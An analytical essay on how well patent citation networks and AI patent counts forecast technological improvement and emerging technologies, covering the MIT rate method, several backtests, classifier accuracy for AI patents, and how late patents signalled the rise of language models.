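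None of the 30 domains used to derive the equation is software. The closest is electronic computation, where Q is calculations per second, which mostly reflects hardware. Singh told MIT News that long-run performance measurements "have rarely, if ever, been made" in software and clinical medicine, which is why a method that works without them would be useful. But without those measurements, nobody can check the estimates for software, which are the highest. It's hard even to say what a K of 2.16 means for systems that exchange information through multiple channels, because there is no agreed Q for them.

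The estimate also extrapolates beyond the data that produced the equation. A K of 2.288 requires an X a little over 0.9, but the highest X among the 30 domains is 0.782, for electronic computation, and the next highest is 0.675, for 3D printing. The equation's estimate of K for electronic computation is three times the measured value.

The shape of the curve matters a lot in that region. The team assumed that K rises exponentially with X. A straight line through the formula's values at X = 0.3 and X = 0.65 would give a K of 0.64 at X = 0.9, about a third of the 1.86 in the table above. The sample has only one domain above 0.7, which favours the lower figure but is far too little evidence to choose between the two curves. Cross-validation with random halves doesn't settle this, because it tests how well the equation estimates domains similar to those already in the sample.

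The ranking is probably right that software improves faster than most technologies, but the specific rates at the top are much less credible. The same caution applies to *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (2024), which uses network centrality to estimate rates for branches of AI.

### Why the method misses acceleration

An early warning should show when a technology starts to improve faster. The MIT method is badly suited to this, partly because its formula gives each domain one constant rate, K. If the rate doubles halfway through a period, the fitted K falls between the old rate and the new one.

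Averaging over the whole patent record makes this worse. If a domain has 10,000 patents and an X of 0.5, and inventors add 1,000 patents with an average score of 0.9, the domain's X rises only to 0.536 and its estimated K from 0.15 to 0.19. The new patents alone would give a K of 1.86. An analyst could calculate X for recent patents only, but the team fitted the equation to averages over long periods, so it might not hold for short ones.

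Because the method ranks patents within each year, it cannot detect a general speed-up of the kind a widely useful new tool might produce. If every technology began to improve twice as fast, the ranks would stay the same, and so would every estimate of K.

Benson, Magee and Singh reply that real rates are remarkably steady. Benson and Magee report that many of their fast-improving domains had stayed fast for more than 35 years and that none had slowed appreciably. Singh, in a 2020 master's thesis also called *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, describes constant annual improvement as a very strong empirical fact and the forecasts as "good enough" for decisions. If the rate hardly ever changes, a 40-year average is a suitable basis for a forecast.

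Independent work partly supports this. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the costs of 53 technologies as if from past dates, using only earlier data. They found that trends sometimes break, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. They also note that computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so a constant rate may be a fair approximation only for spans of 50 years or less. Shorter breaks matter more for early warning, because a forecaster is usually watching for a change over two or three years.

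The age of the data is another difficulty. The network ends with patents granted in 2015, and since US applications take years to reach a grant, most of its newest inventions date from about 2013 or earlier. Updating it is hard because the overlap method needs the American class codes, and Barry and colleagues note that PatentsView, a public database of US patents, stopped reporting them in May 2015.

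### Forecasting or ranking?

Both papers present their tests as evidence that the method can forecast. Benson and Magee found that their best measures still correlated with K when they used patents from up to 12 years earlier, and Triulzi and colleagues ran a similar year-by-year test. But each domain in these tests has a single K, measured over its whole history, and most of those histories end before 2010. The tests therefore show that old patents can be used to estimate a technology's usual speed, but not that patents can predict changes in that speed.

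When a technology has a good performance record, extending its trend line is easier and usually more accurate than using the patent estimate. The regression takes the measured trend as its target, so the patent estimate is at best a noisy copy of that line. Farmer and Lafond treat yearly changes as a steady drift plus random shocks that accumulate. If σ² is the variance of the yearly shocks and a forecaster has m past changes to learn from, the variance of the forecast error (in logarithms) after τ years is σ² × (τ + τ²/m). The first term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the drift.

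With shocks of about 10 per cent a year and a record of 15 past changes, a five-year forecast for a technology with a K of 0.2 would have a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold. The patent interval for the same K was 1.3-fold to 20-fold. Patents are most useful to forecasters when no such record exists, but that is also when their estimates are hardest to verify.

The method is better at ranking technologies than at estimating their rates. Eight of the ten fastest domains by measured K are also among the ten with the highest estimates, and the rank correlation across all 30 is about 0.84. A ranking can be useful even when the rates are rough. Suppose an established technology performs ten times as well as a newcomer and has a K of 0.1, while the newcomer's estimated K is 0.4. The newcomer will catch up after ln(10) ÷ (0.4 − 0.1), or 7.7 years. If its true K is 0.25, catching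 up takes 15 years, and if it is 0.8, just over three. The newcomer catches up in all three cases, but the date is very uncertain.

According to the World Economic Forum (2015), Magee thinks of the method as a rating system like that of Standard & Poor's, the credit-rating agency. Benson told MIT News the same year that it was "more like a real estate agent, and less like Zillow", the website that prices houses automatically, because choosing the right patents takes judgement. The later survey is closer to Zillow, with an online tool that returns a rate for any keyword. The researchers have founded a company, TechNext, to sell the approach and have applied for a patent on it, so they have a commercial interest in its reputation.

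Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), an economist's response to the survey, advises treating the results with caution and suggests testing them fairly by choosing domains at random from the 1,757 and measuring their actual rates in detail. This would be laborious, and for the software domains someone would first have to decide what to measure. The sample would also need to include many domains with an X above 0.8, where no measured technology supports the equation.

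## Can citation networks pick out a new technology before it is widely recognised?

The MIT method gives a rate for a technology that an analyst has already named and gathered patents for. Spotting a new technology is harder, because at first it has no agreed name, no patent class and few patents. Several research groups have backtested citation networks on this task. They choose a past date, give their method only the data from before it, and compare the output with what happened later.

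A backtest is good evidence of early warning if the researchers exclude later knowledge, count the false alarms, and check the results against an outcome that matters beyond patents. None of the tests below does all three.

### Predicting a new patent class

Érdi, Makovi and colleagues (2012), in *Prediction of Emerging Technologies*, tried to detect new fields before the US patent office gave them their own classes. They reasoned that new fields often combine older ones, so an emerging field should appear as a group of patents cited by a similar mix of other fields.

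Érdi and colleagues describe each patent by a citation vector, a list of 36 numbers, one for each broad category of technology, such as coating, drugs or semiconductors. Each number measures the citations the patent has received from that category. A citation counts for more if the citing patent has a short reference list, and citations from the patent's own category are not counted. They then scale the list to a geometric length of 1.

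Suppose three coating patents, with 5, 10 and 10 references, and two clothing patents, with 5 and 10, cite a fabric patent. If each citation has a weight of one divided by the citing patent's number of references, the fabric patent's vector has entries of 0.4 for coating and 0.3 for clothing. Dividing both by the vector's length, √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, gives 0.8 and 0.6. Another fabric patent, which only coating patents cite, has entries of 1 and 0, so the distance between the two is √(0.2² + 0.6²), or about 0.63. Two patents with no citing categories in common would be 1.41 apart.

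Ward's method then groups the patents. It starts with every patent as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. The merges form a tree, which the analyst can cut at different heights to get more or fewer clusters. A branch that is missing at one date and present at the next may be a new field.

Érdi and colleagues tried this on the category for agriculture, food and textiles, partly because the office had created a new class there in 1997, class 442, for woven, knitted and nonwoven fabrics. They used citations up to January 1991 and cut the tree into seven clusters. One contained most of the patents that the office would later move to class 442, and almost no others. Its correlation with the future class was 0.91, six years before the class existed.

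The lead time is measured against the patent office, though, and engineers and investors knew about fabrics long before 1997. By 1991 the set already contained 2,815 patents that would end up in class 442, about 15 per cent of the category. Their number grew by 55 per cent over the next nine years, against 33 per cent for the rest. But the correlation was about as high in 1991 as at the end of 1999, when it was 0.92. The method seems to have detected a large, stable group that lacked a label rather than something new.

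The test may also have used later knowledge. Its set of patents is based on the 1997 classes, so a forecaster in 1991 might not have found all the fabric patents in one category. Tests that rely on patent classes often have this problem, because the patent office keeps revising the classes. Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, found that the patents the office moves to new classes tend to have more citations than others of the same age and original class. New classes are therefore slightly easier to predict from citations than they would be if the office moved patents at random.

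The test had one success and no count of false alarms. Érdi and colleagues acknowledge that the right number of clusters cannot be known in advance, that small clusters are unreliable, and that experts should review any candidate. A new technology would first appear in a small cluster. The method also left out patents with no citation from outside their category. These made up 59 per cent of the patents in 1991 and probably included many of the newest.

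Later work has extended the idea without removing these problems. *Recognition of Emerging Technology Trends* (2016), a follow-up by Érdi's group, looks for emerging trends in how the share of citations from particular patent classes changes. *Forecasting emerging technologies* (Kyebambe, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) uses newly created classes as labelled examples to train a forecasting program. This provides many cases instead of one, but the patent office still decides what counts as new.

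RAND's *Identification and Analysis of Technology Emergence Using Patent Classification* uses a much simpler signal that needs no network, treating a rapid rise in filings under one classification as a sign that a technology is emerging. Érdi and colleagues did not compare their clusters with such a count, so it is unclear how much the citations added.

### Picking out important patents early

*Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (Mariani, Medo and Lafond, 2017) uses a stricter test, based on inventions that turned out to matter to society. Its data cover 6.2 million US patents from 1926 to 2010 and the 46 million citations between them. The test uses a list of historically significant patents that Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo had compiled from experts, textbooks, magazines and internet searches. The list includes the toothbrush, the Post-it note and the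 Game Boy, and 112 of its patents fall within the data.

They compared plain citation counts with PageRank, the centrality measure that Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank gives a patent a high score if other high-scoring patents cite it. Each patent divides half of its own score equally among the patents it cites, and every patent also receives the same small base amount:

score = 0.5 × the sum over citing patents of (citing patent's score ÷ number of patents it cites) + base amount

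A computer gives every patent the same starting score, then recalculates the scores until they settle. If a citing patent has a score of 6 and only one reference, it passes on 3. If it has 30 references, it passes 0.1 to each.

PageRank can find patents that a citation count would miss. A founding patent of genetic engineering, granted in 1980, has 285 citations and ranks third in the whole network. It cites only one other patent, on bacteria with several sets of transferable genes, which ranks sixth as a result, with 16 citations. That patent also cites only one other, which ranks 38th with a single citation. The last case shows that a patent's rank can depend heavily on a single reference in an influential document.

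Truncation lowers the PageRank scores of new patents too, because scores flow from newer patents to the older ones they cite. Very old patents also score poorly in these data, because they have few recorded citations. The highest scores therefore tend to go to patents old enough to have built up citations but recent enough to have good records.

Mariani and colleagues correct for age by comparing each patent with the 15,000 granted closest to it in time:

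rescaled score = (patent's score − average for the 15,000) ÷ standard deviation for the 15,000

A patent with a modest score can now rank highly if most patents of the same age score lower. To test this, the team recalculated all the rankings every six months using only the patents granted by then, which cleanly excludes later citations.

The correction made a large difference to young patents. For each significant patent, the team divided its rank under one measure by its best rank under any of the four they tried, so a measure that always gave the best rank would average 1. One year after grant, plain PageRank averaged 20.8 and rescaled PageRank 1.6. Rescaled PageRank kept its advantage for about 12 years. When the team randomly rewired the citations but kept each patent's citation count over time the same, PageRank lost its advantage over simply counting citations. The pattern of who cites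 whom therefore contains information that the counts don't.

Even the best of these measures, rescaled PageRank, found very little at first. One year after grant, it placed only 1 per cent of the significant patents in the top 1 per cent of its ranking, no better than a random ordering would do. In earlier work on physics papers, the same measure placed more than 30 per cent of milestone papers in the top 0.5 per cent after one year.

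Mariani and colleagues traced part of the gap to the speed of citations, using papers in the journals of the American Physical Society:

| | Average citations | Years to first three citations | Years to first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant patents | 105.6 | 9.6 | 12.0 |
| All patents | 7.4 | 24.9 | 31.4 |
| Milestone physics papers | 457.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| All physics papers | 11.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

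The waiting times cover only documents that eventually received that many citations. Some of the delay for patents may come from poor records, since citations were less well documented before 1947, which affects older patents such as one from 1930. The figures for papers omit citations from other publishers' journals, so papers collect citations even faster than the table suggests. Waiting times for patents are also counted from the grant date, often years after the inventor applied.

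False alarms are a serious problem in both the early and late years of the ranking. The top 0.5 per cent of the full network contains about 31,000 patents. Even if all 112 significant patents were among them, they would make up fewer than four in every thousand. Many of the others are no doubt important too, but the test doesn't show how many.

The age correction also creates false alarms among the newest patents. Suppose only 30 of 15,000 recent patents have a citation, and each has one. The average is 0.002 citations and the standard deviation about 0.045, so a single citation puts a patent 22 standard deviations above the average. Four of the top 15 patents by rescaled PageRank were from 2010, the last year of data, and each had one citation. The journal version, *Early identification of important patents* (2018), suggests that the rescaled measures could help companies and investors detect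 recent trends. With so few citations, an investor would need other evidence to know which of those four to take seriously.

### Forecasting which fields will grow

A forecaster could look for existing fields that are about to expand rather than for individual inventions. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, sorted 9.8 million US patents into about 650 fields by class code. For each year, they calculated what share of a field's citations went to each field, including itself.

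Their model assumes that new knowledge in a field comes from research there and from existing knowledge in the fields it cites. If growth rates are steady, this leads to a simple equation:

growth of a field = own research term + β × average growth of the fields it cites

The average uses the citation shares as weights, and β measures how strongly growth carries over. Suppose two fields each direct half their citations to themselves and half to each other, with a β of 0.5. If their own research terms are 1 per cent and 2.5 per cent, they will grow at 2.75 and 4.25 per cent a year. With no citations between them, the rates would be 2 and 5 per cent, so the links raise the slower field's growth by 0.75 percentage points and lower the faster field's by the same amount.

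In the real data, the team estimated a β of 0.85 for yearly growth and 0.94 for growth over ten years. Fields that cite each other tend to grow together, although a common cause, such as a boom in electronics, could produce some of this pattern.

Pichler and colleagues then fitted the network model to patents from 1947 to 2002 and forecast the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017. They compared it with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts each field from its own past alone. The gain is ARIMA's error minus the network model's, with each error expressed as a percentage of the true number. If a field produced 100 patents, and ARIMA forecast 160 and the network model 140, the errors are 60 and 40 per cent and the gain is 20 percentage points.

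| | With cited fields' actual growth after 2002 | With data up to 2002 only |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 28 points | 20 points |
| Fields where the network model did better on average | 86% | 63% |
| Fields where it did significantly better | 69% | 41% |
| Fields where it did significantly worse | 6% | 18% |

Only the last column describes a real forecast, because nobody in 2002 knew how the cited fields would grow. The result is still respectable, since the network model beat ARIMA on average in all 15 years. But all the forecasts started from the same date, so they are one test of the period after 2002, not 15 separate ones. The average may also overstate the model's advantage. A forecast can be several hundred per cent too high but never more than 100 per cent too low, so a few ARIMA forecasts that were far too high could produce much of the gain. The model helped in 63 per cent of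 fields, which is probably a better guide to what a user could expect.

The model can't detect a new technology because its list of fields never changes, as Pichler and colleagues acknowledge. The list also comes from the latest version of a classification scheme that began in 2013, so a forecaster in 2002 couldn't have used the same fields. The model predicts the number of patents, which was only weakly related to the speed of improvement in the MIT team's data. The team leaves the link between patent networks and falling costs for later work.

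Dekker, Christopoulos and McGregor (2025), in *Dynamic Structures of Knowledge Production*, measured the time until a patent in hydrogen technology was next cited. The median was 1.07 years for fuel cells, 1.66 for storage, 1.74 for production and 2.66 for distribution. They concluded that distribution would become a bottleneck and account for a growing part of the cost of hydrogen.

They also measured each patent's Katz centrality, which counts the patents that cite it, the patents that cite those, and so on, with a discount at every step. A patent one standard deviation higher on this measure received its next citation at a rate about 55 per cent higher. But by their formula, with the largest number of links at 1,660, a citation one step removed counts for only about 1/1,700 of a direct one. Katz centrality is therefore close to a plain citation count, and the result mostly shows that patents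 with many citations soon get another.

Dekker and colleagues fitted their model to the whole record and made no forecast for a later period, so there are no predictions to check. They also used no cost data. The inference from slow citations to rising costs relies on the MIT finding that citation patterns and improvement rates are loosely related across technologies. It also relies on few patents, since only about one observation in a thousand concerns distribution. This analysis therefore adds little evidence for a distribution bottleneck, though there may be one, since hydrogen is difficult to transport.

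### Reading the text instead of waiting for citations

Because citations arrive slowly, some researchers look for new technologies in the text of documents, which is available at publication. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs*, used a small language model to turn sentences into three-part statements, such as "transformer; rely; attention mechanisms". They processed 278,625 papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, and 9,793 US patent applications that mention large language models in the title or abstract.

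The program removes rare and generic terms, groups similar ones into topics, and links two topics when a statement connects them. It then divides the number of statements that involve both topics by the number that involve at least one. If 100 statements involve topic A, 50 involve topic B and 30 involve both, the ratio is 30 ÷ 120, or 0.25. A rise in this ratio over time suggests that the two areas of work are merging.

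This approach avoids the long wait for citations, and it can use words that no classification scheme has adopted yet. Sternfeld and colleagues note that a year after ChatGPT's release, major research databases still had no terms for many of the techniques behind language models. But the patents gave no earlier signal than the papers. Terms related to language models surged in the applications around mid-2024, after similar terms had risen in the papers at the end of 2022. The publication delay alone would produce this gap of about 18 months if companies had filed when researchers posted their papers.

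The study also did not test early warning. Sternfeld and colleagues chose the search term "large language model" when people in the field already knew that the technology mattered. They extracted key terms from the whole period from 2018 to 2024 and filtered out rare words using papers from late 2023. None of this information would have been available to a program running in 2019. The study identified retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, and conversational agents as emerging at the end of 2024, when both were already in wide use. Several other pairs of topics that began to converge after ChatGPT's release were diverging again by 2024. Sternfeld and colleagues leave it to future research to check whether the technologies they identified prove transformative.

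### Why a good backtest overstates real warning

Testing a method only on technologies already known to be important hides its false alarms, which can easily outnumber its correct warnings. Suppose inventors produce 10,000 new technologies, of which 100 will become important. A method flags 60 of those 100, and also 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495. Tested only on the 100, it has a success rate of 60 per cent. Someone using it in real time would receive 555 warnings, of which 60, or 11 per cent, were correct, and would have to act before knowing which ones.

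Experts who compile a list of successful technologies also know how each one turned out, so they can collect its patents using today's names and patent classes. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, describes a program that looks for growing topics in medical papers. It dated the rise of a hepatitis C drug to July 2011, 29 months before US regulators approved it. Gracia adds that the case was chosen because it is famous, and that such a case demonstrates nothing.

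A high prediction score can mislead, even when the test covers a complete population. *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals* (Yousef, Ye and Cheng, 2026) sorted 201,710 new technologies into three patterns of later reuse and tried to predict the pattern from seven features visible in the first year. It defined a new technology as the first US patent to combine two particular class codes. The predictions scored 0.914, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model given only the year in which a technology appeared scored 0.874 and was right just as often.

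This is partly because the data stop in 2022. One of the three patterns was an early plateau, and 79 per cent of the technologies with that pattern had appeared in 2013 or later, so many may have seemed to level off only because the record ended. When the team kept only technologies with ten full years of data, and looked only at those ten years, the score fell to 0.661, while the year alone scored 0.621. The year probably also helps because a random split lets the program learn from technologies of the same year as the ones it has to predict, whereas a real forecaster has no examples from the current year whose outcomes are known.

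The choice of comparison can also exaggerate a method's skill. Gracia's program lists 20 medical topics a year, and counts one as a success if its yearly number of papers triples within about three years and reaches 100. Over six past years, 85 of its 120 picks succeeded. Drawing the same number of topics at random from the whole database would have given 1.8 successes, which makes the program look 47 times better than chance. But the program first narrows the field to promising candidates, and a random draw from those would have given 26.7 successes, so its ranking is about three times better than chance. Trying many versions and keeping the best also biases the results. At one stage, the best combination chosen after seeing the results scored 88, while the same procedure run without seeing them scored 82.

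These figures come from medical papers, and Gracia works for Loxyn, which makes the program and has not published its design. The proposed remedy would also work for patents. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster sets the date, the full set of candidates, the rule for success and the comparison with chance, then publishes a digital fingerprint of the list so that nobody can change it later. Failed lists then count as much as successful ones in judging the method.

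Very few people have published forecasts of emerging topics and then scored them. In September 2026 Gracia surveyed public sources and found no commercial provider or public programme that reports how its own past lists of emerging topics turned out. Gracia found one academic study that set its criteria in advance and then tested them on later data. In that study, 27 per cent of the flagged topics succeeded, against 13.5 per cent of all topics. Another team published ten forecasts in 2020 and promised to score them once the data for 2021 were in, but Gracia could not find the results. Gracia's own sealed lists are due to be scored in early 2029 and early 2030.

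## Do AI patents appear before or after the advances they describe?

Language models are a good test of timing because the dates of the main events are well established. Google researchers posted the Transformer paper in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If patents give early warning, those published between these dates should show something unusual. Checking this requires a count of AI patents, and the available counts differ greatly.

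### What counts as an AI patent

Neither the US nor the Chinese patent office has an official category covering all AI patents, so every count depends on the definition used. The simplest method is to search for keywords. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) searched titles, abstracts, claims and descriptions, and found 67,187 US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) searched only titles for keywords but also used patent class codes, and found nearly twice as many, about 132,000 US patents granted from 1976 to 2019.

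The search terms used to identify AI patents matter a great deal. The appendix to *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) lists terms that WIPO and the British patent office have used. They include deep learning and reinforcement learning, but also regression models, fuzzy logic and k-means clustering, which are decades older than the current wave of AI. The British list even includes words as general as "algorithm" and "predict".

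A more recent approach is to train a program on examples. In 2023 the US patent office released its Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset, which covers about 15.4 million patents and published applications. The office's researchers labelled some patents by hand as AI or not AI, then trained a neural network on them to sort the rest. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40.5 per cent of the patents this classifier flags as AI really are AI (its precision), and that it flags 37.5 per cent of the real AI patents (its recall).

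Fang and colleagues trained their own classifier on the same labelled examples, starting from a language model that had already learned from patent texts. They report a precision of 97.0 per cent and a recall of 91.3 per cent. If a collection contains 100 real AI patents, those rates give roughly these results:

| | US patent office's classifier | Fang and colleagues' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real AI patents found | 38 | 91 |
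| Real AI patents missed | 62 | 9 |
| Other patents flagged by mistake | 55 | 3 |
| Total flagged | 93 | 94 |

The two totals are almost identical and close to the true figure of 100, but more than half the patents in the first group have nothing to do with AI. A chart of yearly totals could therefore look reasonable even though a citation network built from the same patents was mostly wrong.

The office's classifier had a reported accuracy of about 87 per cent, but Fang and colleagues point out that accuracy means little when most patents aren't AI. The three scores together imply that only about 11 per cent of the test patents were AI, so a program that always answered "not AI" would have been right about 89 per cent of the time.

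The comparison probably favors the new classifier somewhat. Fang and colleagues tested it on hand-labelled examples that the office's researchers had screened carefully, and borderline cases are likely to be more common in the full record. The office's researchers have also updated their dataset, and the new version may do better than the old one, but they haven't reported test scores for it.

Fang and colleagues also examined the patents that only one of the two classifiers flagged. They used the patents that both flagged as a benchmark, and compared the number of citations from the disputed patents to the benchmark with the number expected by chance. If 20 per cent of a group's citations to outside patents go to the benchmark, and the benchmark makes up 5 per cent of those outside patents, the ratio is 4. They averaged this ratio with the one for citations in the other direction. In every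 subfield they studied, patents that only the new classifier flagged had stronger links to the benchmark than those that only the office's classifier flagged.

This is fair evidence that the new classifier is better, but it doesn't settle how broadly to define AI. Fang and colleagues classify 21.2 per cent of US patents granted in 2023 as AI, and their largest subfield, "planning", alone covers about 14 per cent of all patents. An analyst who thinks of AI as neural networks would use a much narrower definition.

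The error in identifying AI patents probably varies over time, because technical vocabulary changes. A keyword list or a set of training examples from 2019 contains few of the terms that inventors adopted in 2023, so it is likely to miss a new approach in its first years, when a forecaster most wants to find it. A constant error would do little harm to a timing test, because a classifier that always missed 60 per cent of AI patents would still give correct growth rates.

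### Totals that don't belong on one chart

Several organisations publish headline totals for AI patents:

| Count by | What it counts | Year | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | AI patents granted in China | 2023 | 183,302 |
| Fang and colleagues | AI patents granted in the US | 2023 | 48,197 |
| IFI CLAIMS | AI patents granted worldwide | 2025 | 107,279 |
| IFI CLAIMS | AI applications worldwide | 2025 | 209,518 |
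| WIPO | AI patent families published worldwide | 2025 | over 435,000 |

*AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (July 2026), from the US patent data company IFI CLAIMS, reported that worldwide AI grants had passed 100,000 for the first time. By Fang and colleagues' definition, China alone had far exceeded that number two years earlier. A chart combining the two counts would show AI patenting falling by more than half between 2023 and 2025, when both sources describe rapid growth.

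Patent counts differ partly because they measure different stages of the process. Offices grant patents years after the application and refuse many applications. In the Japan Patent Office's *AI関連発明の出願動向調査（国際編）* (2025), an international survey of AI filings, 54 per cent of about 441,000 Chinese "AI core" patent families were still pending. A count of families therefore includes many inventions that no office has accepted.

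The patenting stage can't explain why IFI counts fewer than half as many AI applications as WIPO counts families. One family can contain several applications, so with matching definitions IFI's number should be the larger. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) relies partly on IFI's data, but the two definitions of AI must differ widely. The sources are much closer on the size of generative AI, which IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) puts at about 48,000 applications, or 23 per cent of all AI applications, and WIPO puts at about 38,000 families, or 8.7 per cent of AI families.

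Levels from different sources therefore can't be compared. Changes within a series that one team compiled using one definition are more informative, and WIPO's is the most detailed such series for generative AI.

### The language-model wave in WIPO's series

WIPO counts each patent family in the year an office first published any of its documents. The number of generative AI families rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. More families appeared in 2024 and 2025 combined than from 2014 through 2023.

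The growth rates gave a late signal. The count grew by about 45 per cent a year between 2017 and 2023 and by about 35 per cent in 2024, then doubled in 2025. At the beginning of 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, an analyst would have seen growth in generative AI patenting slow down.

The 18-month publication delay accounts for most of this. Most families published in 2024 date from mid-2022 to mid-2023, so inventors filed many of them before ChatGPT existed. The surge began to dominate only in 2025, when offices published the applications from mid-2023 to mid-2024. WIPO correctly predicted such a surge in its 2024 report, but it used the excitement about ChatGPT to predict patents.

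The breakdown by type of model would have misled a forecaster more seriously:

| Families published | 2023 | 2025 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 881 | about 14,100 | 16 |
| Generative adversarial networks | 2,370 | 5,245 | 2.2 |
| Diffusion models | 441 | nearly 4,000 | 9 |
| All generative AI | about 14,000 | 37,808 | 2.7 |
| International families, all generative AI | 1,931 | 3,297 | 1.7 |

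A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce artificial images and the other to tell them from real ones. These networks led image generation for much of the 2010s, but WIPO now describes them as no longer at the forefront. A forecaster who ranked approaches by patent count at the end of 2023 would have wrongly favored them over language models, because the newest patents on adversarial networks still outnumbered those on language models by 2.7 to 1, more than a year after ChatGPT became available.

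Part of the sixteenfold rise in language-model patent families may come from a change in wording. WIPO sorts families by what their titles, abstracts and claims mention. Language models are by definition autoregressive, meaning they generate each piece of text from the pieces before it, but WIPO's separate "autoregressive" category grew only from 126 to 557 families. WIPO suggests that applicants now prefer the phrase "large language model". Google's Transformer patents are titled *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks*, so the language-model count may well leave out the invention that led to the rise.

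The speech category shows a similar problem. The number of patent families fell in 2024, while companies were developing voice cloning, music generation and real-time spoken conversation. WIPO suggests that developers may now build voice systems on general language models, so the patents are counted under text. If so, the count fell because the technology had changed, though a reader could easily mistake the drop for a loss of interest.

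The patent record arguably contained some early warning. Generative AI patent families grew by about 45 per cent a year from 2017, and their share of all AI families rose from 4.2 per cent that year to 6.1 per cent in 2023. Someone tracking them in 2021 could have seen that the field was expanding quickly. But WIPO's survey of the category dates from 2024, after ChatGPT had made it famous, and a forecaster in 2021 would have had to think of grouping those patents together. The forecaster would also have learned little from the growth about language models, which were a small part of the total.

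Fang and colleagues' series for natural language processing is a better candidate, because this AI subfield had a name long before ChatGPT. US grants in it rose steadily from almost nothing in the early 2000s to 7,930 in 2020, a sign of interest in language technology. The number then fell moderately, just before language models became mass-market products. Fang and colleagues note that US patenting has declined since 2020, in AI and elsewhere, so the fall probably reflects the wider decline rather than events in language research. IFI CLAIMS likewise finds that US grants for AI are down about 7 per cent from 2023.

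International families, which owners publish in at least two jurisdictions, grew by only about 31 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, below the long-run average of 43 per cent for all generative AI families. Perhaps patenting of the inventions that owners value most never surged. Alternatively, WIPO mentions that many owners may have filed only at home so far and may extend their patents abroad later. It adds that Chinese applicants, who account for most generative AI families, usually file only in China. Later data should show which explanation matters more.

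WIPO's percentages also imply that most of the recent growth in AI patenting came from outside generative AI. If 14,000 families were 6.1 per cent of the total in 2023, that total was about 230,000. By 2025 it had grown by about 205,000, and generative AI accounts for only about 24,000 of the increase. Inventors may be applying older kinds of AI more widely or mentioning AI more often in patents on ordinary software, but the totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

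### How long the Transformer took to show up

The same delay appears with a single invention, the Transformer. The table gives the months elapsed since 12 June 2017, when Google's researchers posted the paper.

| Event | Date | Months after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Offices publish Google's patent application | November 2018 | 17 |
| The US office grants the first patent | October 2019 | 28 |
| A granted US patent lists a citation to the application | July 2020 | 37 |
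| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 65 |
| Adversarial networks still lead language models in the year's patent families | End of 2023 | 78 |
| Language models lead by nearly three to one | End of 2025 | 102 |
| WIPO reports the 2025 figures | July 2026 | 109 |

The patent's text appeared after the design was already known, but almost exactly four years before ChatGPT, the product that made the design famous. Whether the patent came before or after the advance therefore depends on whether the advance is the design or the product.

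Those four years would have been useful to a forecaster who had recognised the patent as important, but at the time little set it apart from the many other new applications. The July 2020 citation came from another patent in Google's own family, so it wasn't evidence of outside interest. Mariani and colleagues' best network measure did no better than chance at picking out significant patents one year after grant, which for this patent would have been October 2020. Someone who had read the paper, or noticed how quickly other researchers were adopting the design, would have had better evidence sooner.

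Reasoning models, a later advance, have followed the same course. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. WIPO describes them as a new frontier for patenting and dates their rise to the release of OpenAI's o1 series in late 2024. If an engineer had filed a patent application in response to o1 in October 2024, an office would normally have published it in April 2026. WIPO took its data in March 2026 and counted publications only up to the end of 2025, so its figures can include very few of the applications that reasoning models inspired.

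### One company's campaign

SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, owns the most generative AI patents in WIPO's ranking, with 2,985 families, more than Tencent, Baidu or Google. All but seven were published in 2024 or 2025, and SoftBank filed virtually all of them in 2023.

SoftBank's filings account for most of the recent growth in Japan's figures. WIPO counts 398 generative AI families from Japanese inventors in 2023 and 3,835 in 2025, growth of 210 per cent a year and by far the fastest among the leading countries. Without SoftBank's families, the 2025 figure would be about 860 and the growth about 47 per cent a year, close to the long-run world average. SoftBank also accounts for about a sixth of the worldwide increase between 2024 and 2025. Without it, the number of generative AI families worldwide would have grown by 85 per cent in 2025 instead of doubling.

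The surge also appears in the Japan Patent Office's *令和７年度簡易型技術動向調査「ビジネス関連発明」調査報告書*, a survey of patent applications on software for management, commerce, finance and services. Applications mainly about such software rose from 9,620 filed in 2022 to 17,122 filed in 2023, and the office attributes the increase to the spread of generative AI.

SoftBank filed 9,317 of these applications between 2020 and 2023, against 1,141 in the previous five years. NEC was second with 1,567. The survey doesn't break down SoftBank's total by year, but if the company had kept to its earlier pace of about 230 a year through 2022, it would have filed about 8,600 in 2023, more than the entire national increase of 7,502. Even at twice that pace through 2022, it would have filed about 7,900 in 2023. Generative AI probably caused the jump, but mainly through its effect on SoftBank.

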